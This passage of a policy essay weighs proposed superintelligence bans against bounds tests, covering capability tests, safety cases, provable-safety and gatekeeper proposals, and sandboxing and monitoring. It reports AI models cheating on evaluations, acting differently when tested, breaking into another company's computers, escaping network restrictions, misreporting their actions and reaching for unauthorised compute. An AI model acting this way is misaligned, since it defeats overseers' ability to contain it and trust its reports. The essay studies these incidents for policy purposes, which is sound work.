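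The change also moves the burden of proof. Under the 2024 condition, a regulator would reject a model unless its developer had shown its limits. Under a ban on a capability, a prosecutor would have to show that the model had the capability or that the developer had been reckless, so unclear evidence tends to favor the developer.

Both bills reduce this problem in other ways. Under the American bill, the department must approve an advanced model before anyone deploys it, so an unclear result could keep the model off the market. The department could even require developers to demonstrate bounds, because the bill lets it write the rules for the review process. In the British draft, the presumption of risk makes prosecution easier, and ministers can stop work based on a reasonable belief.

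The British draft requires the minister who sets the precautions to explain to Parliament which dangers they address, how each precaution works, and why they are adequate without being excessive. Developers then only have to follow them. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil argued for the reverse, with developers having to provide evidence of safety. The British requirement protects companies from arbitrary rules, but it also leaves the government to answer questions that nobody in the industry can yet answer.

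The table applies the two approaches to four systems, one of them hypothetical. It relies on press accounts for the American bill and on ControlAI's published draft for the British one.

| System | Sanders–Casar bill | Sobel's bill |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Far below the compute trigger, and not a superintelligence | Lawful, since it has none of the four skills |
| GPT-4 | Stays in use, but nobody may modify it during the pause | Lawful to operate |
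| Dean Ball's imagined GPT-7, superhuman at mathematics, coding and law but not dangerous | Probably forbidden if those abilities extend to most fields | Lawful unless it could defeat the authorities, but its developer risks prosecution if its hacking skill rose |
| A small agent built to break into networks without human direction | Below the trigger, though the department may restrict dangerous abilities | Illegal to develop if the work materially improves that skill |

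Ball's GPT-7 example is a problem for the Sanders–Casar definition, which counts breadth of ability even where nobody can identify a danger. The British definition avoids this problem, although the rules on precursors may bring it back.

The small hacking agent would expose a weakness in a pure bounds test. Its developer might be able to prove that the agent only breaks into networks, which would satisfy a task bound. Sobel's bill would prohibit the agent because its task is hacking.

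### Whether a law can define superintelligence

Sam Raus, a writing fellow at Young Voices, argued in the conservative outlet Townhall that there is no technical, scientific or legal definition of when a model has become superintelligent. He expects a broad ban to stop AI models from improving at all. He prefers enforcing existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft, amending them where necessary, and regulating what AI does rather than how intelligent it is.

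The definitions of superintelligence disagree, which is a more serious objection than the lack of an existing legal definition, since an Act of Congress or Parliament can supply its own, as these bills do. Sobel has used two definitions, and Sanders and Casar described their own bill in two ways on the day they announced it. In January 2026, peers heard that there was still debate about what superintelligence is and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises a practical difficulty. Computers have beaten people at particular tasks for decades, so a regulator would have to decide when improvement across enough tasks becomes unacceptable.

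Vagueness matters more in criminal law than in ordinary regulation. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and an engineer facing 20 years in prison would certainly make that argument. A compute trigger is much safer from that challenge because a developer can count operations before starting. The vague part of the American bill would therefore matter less during the pause and more once the department began to authorise large models.

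Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence", according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. A statutory definition would override this usage in court, but voters who adopted Trump's term could easily mistake a ban on superintelligence for a ban on chatbots.

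Raus's alternative works for most harms from AI. If an agent steals money, the police can investigate and a court can order compensation. The alternative doesn't work for the case in Sobel's definition, in which the system has defeated the police. That harm has to be prevented, which requires some way to recognise the danger beforehand. People who consider the case unrealistic will see little reason to accept the drawbacks of an unclear law.

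Miotti responds to the charge that a ban would stop AI in general by writing that superintelligence "is something else entirely" and that AI in general is vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. This fairly describes what ControlAI wants, and the British definition is narrow enough to support his answer. The rules on precursors support it less well, because ordinary progress in general models tends to improve the four skills. ControlAI could strengthen its answer by stating the baseline for a material improvement and publishing examples of new models that would be lawful.

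Raus also doubts that China would obey an international ban, and thinks an American ban would let companies like DeepSeek move ahead. Miotti replies that a national ban must come with international agreements, which the United States and its allies would back with deterrence and their control over advanced chips. He no longer asks for a global regulator, although *A Narrow Path* proposed international inspectors and a joint laboratory. Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev.

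Those negotiations produced limits that applied to both sides. The American bill would instead permanently ban superintelligence at home, whether or not China agreed to anything, and make it national policy to seek agreements afterwards. Raus's objection is therefore stronger against Sanders and Casar than against Aguirre, who would let the United States lift its pause if other countries refused to join. Sanders and Casar's best reply is Tegmark's argument that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot control. But that argument applies only to superintelligence, so it doesn't justify the pause, which would also stop useful and fairly controllable models while Chinese companies kept training theirs.

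### The bills at the end of 2026

Current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the American bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Sanders had also appeared alongside Bannon at a conference on AI, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the two were already on the same side over data centres. The company chiefs who had called for a slower pace did not go nearly as far as the bill. TechRadar contrasts Sanders's permanent ban with OpenAI's idea of raising limits on intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve.

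The Sanders and Casar bill and the British draft both go further than the Statement on Superintelligence, which would allow the prohibition to end once scientists and the public were satisfied. Neither bill includes such a condition, and although Congress or Parliament could repeal the law at that point, the bills don't commit them to consider it. Under the British draft, a developer could not use as a defence that it had followed a safety code or meant to benefit people.

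The Senate bill, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The Standard reported in November that neither had become law. The bills conflict with the administration's policy because their approval duty amounts to mandatory licensing before companies release new models, which Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out.

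Both bills will expire in January 2027, when the members elected in November's midterms take their seats, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. Sanders said in a speech late in 2026 that he would revive his. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the original sponsors in the House, wants a pause, regulation and a ban at the top of her party's agenda "on day 1". A new Congress could give the bill hearings and perhaps a vote, but Trump can veto legislation until January 2029, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Supporters are therefore also looking to the next presidential election. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that supporters regard the ban as a top priority for Democratic candidates, and Sanders wants those candidates to start talking about it now.

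In Britain, Sobel's bill is a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time without the government's help. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, on the day Sobel introduced the bill, that the government would not back it but was exploring narrower measures on national security. Later that month, over 70 parliamentarians from several parties called on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt ControlAI's bill. That is a substantial number for such a campaign, but a small share of the 650 MPs and several hundred members of the House of Lords.

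## Whether any general-purpose system could pass a bounds test today

Sanders, Casar and Sobel's proposals to ban superintelligence don't depend on whether anyone knows how to bound a general system. Miotti's and Tegmark's do, because their rules hold back general AI only while developers are unable to meet them. Miotti thinks a general system could in principle be bounded, and a developer who managed it could obtain a licence by meeting his condition.

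Whether any general-purpose system could pass a bounds test today depends on what evidence the regulator accepts. Capability tests support the weakest claims about a system's limits, safety cases support stronger ones, and mathematical proofs support the strongest.

### Capability tests

A capability test gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and records what it does. David Dalrymple, who designed the Safeguarded AI research programme at the British agency ARIA, explains in *Safeguarded AI* (2024) why a good test result is not a bound. The tester samples answers to the questions and calculates how often they are unsafe. That rate applies only to those questions, and a user may word a request differently. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 1,000^20, or 10^60, possible prompts of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber any test set,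 and scaffolding multiplies the possibilities further.

Dalrymple would prefer a guarantee that the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below a stated percentage for every one of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. Sampling alone cannot establish a claim about every condition.

Testers now have trouble even measuring what the newest models can do. The non-profit METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks, and the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts.

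| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work, so a regulator looking for a maximum would learn almost nothing from it.

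In a November update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also found that models did worse where success depends on judgment, and METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

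Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, because companies' internal data show it completing much shorter tasks. If he is right, general models are less dangerous now than benchmarks suggest. But a developer can't treat a model's current weakness as a bound on its abilities, since better scaffolding or more training might remove it.

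Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI reported more of these signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and concludes that similar scores on alignment tests may hide a decline. A regulator has less reason to trust a passing result if the model might behave differently outside the test.

### Safety cases

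In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case in relation to a given context. The developer has to explain why the system, with its safeguards, will not cause unacceptable harm in that context.

Suppose the developer of a general assistant wants to show that criminals cannot use it to design a virus. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 100, a separate screening program misses one in 100 of those answers, and human reviewers miss one in ten of the answers the program misses. If the three safeguards fail independently, one dangerous request in 100,000 succeeds. But if any wording that gets past the model also gets past the screening program, the figure is one in 1,000. An assessor would spend a lot of time on whether the failures are independent, and the developer could again offer only test results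 as evidence.

A safety case can make a general model's risk in a particular use look acceptable, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what the model can do. Its value also depends on who decides what is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, and the duty it describes doesn't cover companies that build products on another company's model. To cover agents, a regulator would need a further safety case from the company that gave the model tools such as a browser or a payment card.

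On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI would ideally like this documentation to amount to a safety case, but it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

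The guidelines cover training, containing models and monitoring their actions. One recommendation is an alert system that can pause a run automatically. Researchers would also write dissents to the safety argument, and senior leaders would have to approve the argument. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to deployment. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed them but did not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Like Miotti and Wasil, he worries about relying on a list of risks.

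OpenAI therefore agrees with Miotti that evidence should come before training, but admits that developers cannot yet provide evidence of the quality that nuclear regulators expect. But under its guidelines, OpenAI's own leaders judge the argument, while Miotti wants an independent regulator to do so.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building anything more powerful, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested comparing models using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability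 of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Perplexity has an advantage over a compute cap because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. But it condenses everything a model has learned into one number, so a regulator couldn't tell from it whether the model had improved at chemistry or at writing poetry.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's programme of proof

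*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes a technical programme for meeting Tegmark's demand for a quantitative guarantee. It proposes that powerful AI should consist of software that carries a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification. Secure hardware would check the proof and refuse to run any program without a valid one. The paper compares this with drug approval, except that the chips would enforce the rule automatically.

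The idea relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. If a proof is a string of 100 binary digits, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, candidates. If the problem splits into two parts that each need 50 digits, there are only about 2 × 10^15. AI can help find useful ways to split a problem, and nobody has to trust that AI, because a small program can check the result. One checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite has only 300 lines of code. They would let AI write the software and the proof, but not the checker.

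Their method has four steps:

1. An AI system learns how to do a task, usually by training a neural network.
2. People, with AI assistance, write the specification that the software must meet.
3. AI turns what the network has learned into ordinary code.
4. AI finds a proof that the code meets the specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify, so the finished system they propose would generally not be a neural network. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because neural networks are better than other software at learning but have no special advantage when running. That is plausible for a sorting program, one of their test problems, but much less certain for a language model, whose knowledge may not fit into any code that people or AI can write.

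Tegmark and Omohundro also acknowledge that an AI may need to be at roughly AGI level before it can turn all of its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro's alternative is to have a second AI study the first one's weights, extending today's interpretability research. If neither method works below AGI level, developers may need to build a system to learn whether it is safe, which is also a problem with Tegmark's standards.

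The programme's proponents argue that general systems might pass a strict bounds test in the future. Today's models would fail it, and the proponents themselves say most would have to be replaced by a different kind of software.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

Dalrymple wanted to keep the neural network and put a "gatekeeper" around it. AI and human experts would first write a mathematical model of the part of the world in which the network would operate, along with a limit on the probability of harm. Developers would then adjust the network to make it easier to verify. Finally, AI would search for a proof that the network stays within the limit when it acts in the modelled world, and a formally verified checker would confirm the proof.

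Dalrymple's examples were balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains, planning clinical trials and allocating capacity in mobile phone networks. The method was meant to apply widely, but each proof would cover one job. A proof for a general agent would need a model of every environment where the owner might use the agent.

He hoped that successful demonstrations would also change the politics. If governments believed that guaranteed systems could make the world safe within 15 years and meanwhile provide more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI, he thought they could rationally agree to use powerful AI only in this way. Mateusz similarly hoped that bounded products would reduce the losses from a ban, although Dalrymple set the required benefit much lower.

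In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained the verifiable networks. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have failed to find a suitable team.

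In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann adds that international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity the first application.

The change ended the project that was supposed to demonstrate a verified network outperforming ordinary systems in a realistic simulation, so a regulator can't cite such a result as evidence that a strict standard is achievable. The change does not show that verifying powerful networks is impossible.

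### What engineers have proved

The best example of software in use whose proven bounds held up is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small central part of an operating system. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

However, programmers wrote seL4 by hand, knew what each part was for and could state precisely what it must never do. Tegmark and Omohundro say the work took "gargantuan effort", and Ammann says that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

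Engineers can also prove properties of control systems without testing every situation. Suppose a controller halves a machine's positioning error at each step. The square of the error then falls to a quarter of its previous value, so the error never grows, whatever the starting position. Engineers call a quantity that always falls in this way a Lyapunov function.

Ammann says a direct proof may not be tractable for a neural network that controls a power grid. Researchers can instead train a second network to act as a more complicated version of a Lyapunov function, then check that it has the right properties. She considers this approach promising for control systems. Her list of possible applications includes operating systems, medical devices and energy planning, but not a general assistant.

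AI has since improved at writing verified code and finding proofs, the kind of work that Tegmark and Omohundro found hardest in 2023. Ammann expects fleets of AI agents to do much more of it. As they do, she says, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to inspect carefully.

### The gap between a model and the world

A proof applies to a mathematical description of a system, and that description may be wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove a real AGI safe. He says a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories, and that a design simple enough to prove safe might need an infeasible amount of computation.

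New physics is probably a smaller problem than human behavior. Engineers still use Newton's laws for bridges, even though physicists have replaced them for other purposes. Tegmark and Omohundro say that it is easy to write a specification under which nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. But an attacker who persuades an employee to hand over a password can get in without violating that specification.

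A payment limit has the same weakness. A developer could prove that an agent's payment software will never send more than £100 without approval. The agent could still send ten payments of £99, or ask a colleague to pay. A better specification would forbid the ten payments. To rule out the request to a colleague, though, the developer would need to model how colleagues respond to persuasive emails.

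Tegmark and Omohundro reply that if nobody could ever prove a system safe, there must be a way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AI might find it. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every situation consistent with a set of assumptions can be proved from those assumptions.

This argument works when the assumptions describe the whole system precisely. If they leave something open, such as whether a clerk will approve a forged invoice, the theorem only guarantees that some situation fitting the description is unsafe. The real clerk might never approve the invoice. Assuming too much is more dangerous, because a developer who wrongly assumes that clerks always catch forgeries could have a valid safety proof for an unsafe system.

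Ammann proposes a monitor that compares what is happening with what the mathematical model predicts. When the two diverge, the monitor warns people and a simpler backup controller takes over. This suits a power grid, where sensors report trouble quickly and engineers know what a safe state looks like, better than an office agent, which may already have sent an email by the time anyone notices a problem.

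One researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* suspects that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. This goes too far, because a developer can prove that payment software enforces its limit no matter how complex the agent making the requests is.

### The record of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. It was one of the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta admitted to that summer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

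On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access despite the company's restrictions. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

OpenAI next cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. It also sometimes continued tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business.

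OpenAI's restrictions on what an agent could reach failed twice in three months, even though the company had more expertise and money than most permit applicants would have. A regulator who approved OpenAI's stated access limits would have relied on a false claim. These failures are a strong reason not to accept a developer's word that it has limited what an agent can reach.

The incidents do not show that stronger containment is impossible, since a developer can close a gap once it finds one. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that tests can identify a bad model before release, though passing them proves much less than failing them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. Its alignment scores were mostly similar to those of GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

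### Limits on the system around the model

Some researchers think a regulator does not need to understand a model if other software reliably limits what it can do. This is the most hopeful argument that a general-purpose system could pass a bounds test, because the developer would have to prove something about a small, ordinary program rather than about billions of weights. For example, a general model could run on a computer whose isolation rests on verified software like seL4.

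OpenAI moved in this direction after July. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, said that frontier training should have no live internet access. OpenAI now puts models in restricted environments, or sandboxes, inside virtual machines on a network cut off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out so that engineers can find weaknesses. IT之家 adds that OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

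There is some evidence that better safeguards work. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of past cases in which a model had taken unwanted actions. The system caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low severity. In one missed case, though, the model tried without good reason to access computing resources that belonged to other employees. The attempt failed, but a regulator checking an access list would have wanted to know about it.

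OpenAI already knew about these cases, so the replay is weak evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour. Stopping a model quickly also helps only after somebody has noticed a problem. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern and gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the activity, leaving an hour in which an agent could do a lot of damage.

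OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it combines sandboxes with monitoring, alignment and other safeguards. It relies on containment most during training. Alignment and system-wide controls become more important when it gives deployed models wider access, so containment, the strongest kind of bound, is least available for the agents that customers most want to buy.

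### Which tests a general system could pass

A general-purpose model could probably pass some tests of resource bounds today if its developer fixed its computation and cut off its internet access, as Miotti suggested. It would remain a general-purpose system within demonstrated limits on computation and access, and could still write reports or answer questions for the people in the room.

The same model would fail a test of its abilities. It might know how to make a dangerous pathogen and explain this to a user, and no existing method could rule this out. Miotti's original condition would therefore exclude it, unless regulators accepted strict control of who used it, as he suggested for a more powerful AlphaFold.

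An agent on the open internet would do worse, as in the permit example. ControlAI's 2025 wording might let a regulator accept a safety case that relied on monitoring and refusals. Under Tegmark's standard, the developer would also have to calculate how likely the agent was to escape human control and defend the figure. That would be very hard for an agent whose abilities METR cannot measure to within a factor of 800.

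## How openly the proposals say they are bans

If nobody can yet show the limits of a general agent, a strict rule that requires such limits stops general agents, whatever its authors call it. Some authors use the word "ban" or "halt" from the start, while others write about safety standards or better designs and leave readers to work out the effect. The table lists the proposals most explicit about stopping something first. For each proposal, it gives a short quotation, what the rule bounds, who has to prove what, and how the restriction could end.

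| Proposal | In its authors' words | What it bounds | Who must prove | What counts as proof | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | "Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence" | Training compute and some research | Nobody, since proof does not lift the cap | A count of FLOP | Agreement among scientists, then governments |
| Sanders–Casar bill | "Ban Artificial Superintelligence" | Broad ability compared with people's, plus a pause above 10^25 FLOP | Prosecutors for the ban, developers for later approvals | Rules that a new department would write | None for the ban; for the pause, a working department |
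| Sobel's bill | "Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill" | Ability to defeat the state, and four dangerous skills | Prosecutors, helped by a presumption of risk | Expert judgement of a "material improvement" | None |
| Aguirre | "The Gate must remain closed to (full) AGI and superintelligence" | Compute, and the mix of autonomy, generality and intelligence | Developers | A quantitative guarantee | A guarantee for AGI; an international agreement for superintelligence |
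| *A Narrow Path* | "prevent development of AI that we do not have control of" | Unbounded systems, escape, self-improvement, general intelligence | Developers | A justification that an independent regulator accepts | A 20-year target |
| Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* | AGI "paused" | Loss of control | Developers | A quantitative guarantee | Any developer meets the standard |
| Mateusz | "some other, safer, kind of AI" | Effects inside and outside a chosen domain | Developers | Missing abilities and ways to interrupt | Not needed, since it is a design |
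| Conjecture | "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs" | The kind and level of reasoning | Developers | Reasoning steps that people can read | Not needed, though it assumes a ban elsewhere |

The campaigners say openly that they want to ban superintelligence. They are less consistent about AGI, and least open about the general-purpose models people already use. MIRI's researchers are the exception, because they publish a limit that would rule out new models of GPT-4's size and explain why they want it.

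The Sanders–Casar bill has a plainly worded title but is not candid about its scope. The title mentions only superintelligence, but the law's first effect would be to pause training on every model above half the size of GPT-4. Tegmark's essay sounds like a proposal for ordinary product standards, but when a reader asked him, he confirmed that it would prohibit releasing systems without a guarantee.

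The word "unbounded" may do the most to hide that a proposal is a ban. The blogger starship006 (2024) was looking for expensive conditions and doubted that anyone could draw a sensible line on coding assistants. The blogger called ControlAI's rule against AIs improving AIs extreme but listed the rule against unbounded AIs as reasonable. Applied strictly, the rule against unbounded AIs would cost companies far more, since they could not sell a general model at all. The blogger may have imagined a lenient regulator or accepted the cost.

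### How the wording changed

Miotti's wording changed most often. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil asked for a "global compute cap" and "affirmative safety evaluations". The 2024 plan referred to conditions for safety. In 2025, ControlAI proposed to lawmakers a regulator that would let countries "harness the benefits of practical AI", and listed "No Superintelligent AIs" among the prohibited capabilities. The title of Miotti's September 2026 article for LBC included "We must ban it".

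The audience probably explains some of this. The 2025 brief was written for governments that had just set up AI safety institutes and might be willing to give those institutes more power. By the time of the LBC article, hundreds of prominent people had signed a call for a prohibition, and three companies had admitted that their systems had broken into other companies' computers.

Aguirre's text became more direct even though his title became gentler. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* avoided the term AGI in 2023, while *Keep the Future Human* names AGI as the thing to stop. It also separates "prohibited development" from powerful general systems that institutions should manage. Aguirre wants definitions of the first to be "as crisp as possible" and expects many grey areas in the second. This is an honest way to present a mixed proposal, because readers can see which part is the ban.

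Tegmark wrote of a "paused" AGI in 2024, and in 2025 he openly wanted a ban on unsafe superintelligence. Conjecture did not ask for a law in its 2023 post on Cognitive Emulation, but by December 2024 Leahy and Alfour were referring readers to *A Narrow Path* for one.

Other safety advocates had a practical reason for avoiding both kinds of language. *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026) says that the right policies were hard to design before AI's radical effects had appeared. Many safety advocates, including Anthropic, therefore focused on measures that kept options open and prepared for a fast response.

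### The case for an open ban

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who oppose bans, give good reasons for stating bans openly. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes the opposition to California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars who thought the government was exceeding its authority. The justifications for the bill did not convince people who rejected what Narayanan and Kapoor call its "unstated premises".

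In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor challenge advocates of restriction to say where they would stop, and whether they would restrict models with public weights, require approval for every release, or limit where researchers can go. If advocates can't answer, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the advocates' demands to grow as AI improves.

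MIRI's draft sets out rules for existing models, an approval threshold for training and tracking of some researchers. Many voters would hate these measures, but they could judge them. Tegmark leaves the equivalent decisions to regulators who don't exist yet.

Openness may also help with rival countries. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that the race to superintelligence has to be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. His reasoning fits the invented payoffs in the section on Tegmark, where rushing makes sense only for a country whose rival will rush. He adds that a government can bring about the worst outcome by assuming it will happen.

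A foreign government can interpret a public ban more easily than a standard whose strictness depends on a regulator's unpublished decisions, but it would still want inspections.

### The case for a standard

A standard makes the people who know the product best responsible for showing that it is safe. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that manufacturers in mature high-risk industries have to show that they keep risks acceptably low, and that regulators often ask for evidence of safety even for infants' cribs. Carlsmith thinks a company whose failure could kill everyone should have to provide a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that a neutral third party should have to certify it before the company can proceed.

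A standard also rewards progress, because a developer that found a way to demonstrate limits next year could apply for approval without waiting for a new treaty or Act. Under MIRI's treaty, the developer wouldn't benefit from that discovery until governments agreed to lift the halt. People who disagree about superintelligence can also support the same standard, since someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched may still want proof that an agent won't empty bank accounts.

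That broad support may not last. If some supporters expect the standard to screen out bad products and others expect it to stop AGI, they will quarrel as soon as the regulator refuses a popular assistant. Authors can avoid this by saying at the outset that they expect every current general agent to fail the standard.

### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants

Companies regularly meet the strict standards that supporters of AI standards point to in other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved around 50 new drugs in a typical recent year, and roughly one in ten candidates that enter human trials is eventually approved.

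MIRI counted about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. If each had a one-in-ten chance of approval, independently of the others, the chance that all 30 would fail is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Miotti's and Tegmark's arguments imply that all 30 would fail a strict test. Drugs usually fail for reasons specific to each molecule, but these models would all fail because nobody knows how to demonstrate the limits of such a system.

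Drug regulators also accept weaker evidence than Miotti would. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without agreeing on how they work. Trials are good enough because a molecule does not change between the trial and the pharmacy, and because doctors can stop prescribing it. Regulators also weigh benefits, so patients can get chemotherapy drugs whose risks would be unacceptable in a headache pill. A quantitative limit on the risk of catastrophe, like those that Aguirre and Tegmark want, does not let benefits offset risk in this way.

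Aircraft standards grew out of experience. Congress introduced federal certification in 1926, more than 20 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Certified designs can still prove unsafe. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people, and let it return once Boeing had changed it. This history supports Dean Ball's preference for learning from releases. Tegmark replies that superintelligence might leave no one alive to learn from it.

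The closest parallel is nuclear power. In 1976, California forbade new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven method for permanently disposing of high-level waste. For decades afterwards the state never found that this condition had been met, and nobody built a plant there beyond those already under way. The law was written as a condition, but companies could not meet it by designing better reactors, because only the federal government could approve a disposal method. Utilities sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting the state's explanation that its purpose was economic. The stated purpose was decisive because federal law reserves nuclear safety for federal regulators.

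A strict standard seems to become a ban when an applicant who did everything anyone knows how to do would still fail. By that test, Tegmark's standard is an ordinary one for a tumour scanner but currently a ban for a general agent. It is less final than the California law, since a developer could in principle invent a way to meet it. A legislature could help people tell a strict standard from a ban by requiring the regulator to publish what a passing application would contain and to report each year how many companies applied and how many passed.

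### Narayanan and Kapoor against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences and bans on publishing weights. They think such policies can't last, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and falling costs make monitoring data centres increasingly impractical. Nuclear controls work to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to do without, and they see no equivalent for AI. In the later essay, they estimate that the most capable models are only months ahead of publicly available ones, so controls would delay wider access by months at best.

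They also consider these policies brittle. If a country relies on keeping dangerous AI scarce, one leak of weights or one cheaper training method could leave it exposed. A market with few models is also risky because a flaw in one can affect every product that depends on it. In the 2000s, computer worms spread easily because so many machines ran Windows.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For years, programs that find software flaws have outperformed people at parts of the job. They are freely available, and defenders use them to fix systems before attackers get in. To guard against biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

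They consider uncontrollable AI a speculative risk and think research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers, in early 2025, gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. In the meantime, they think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

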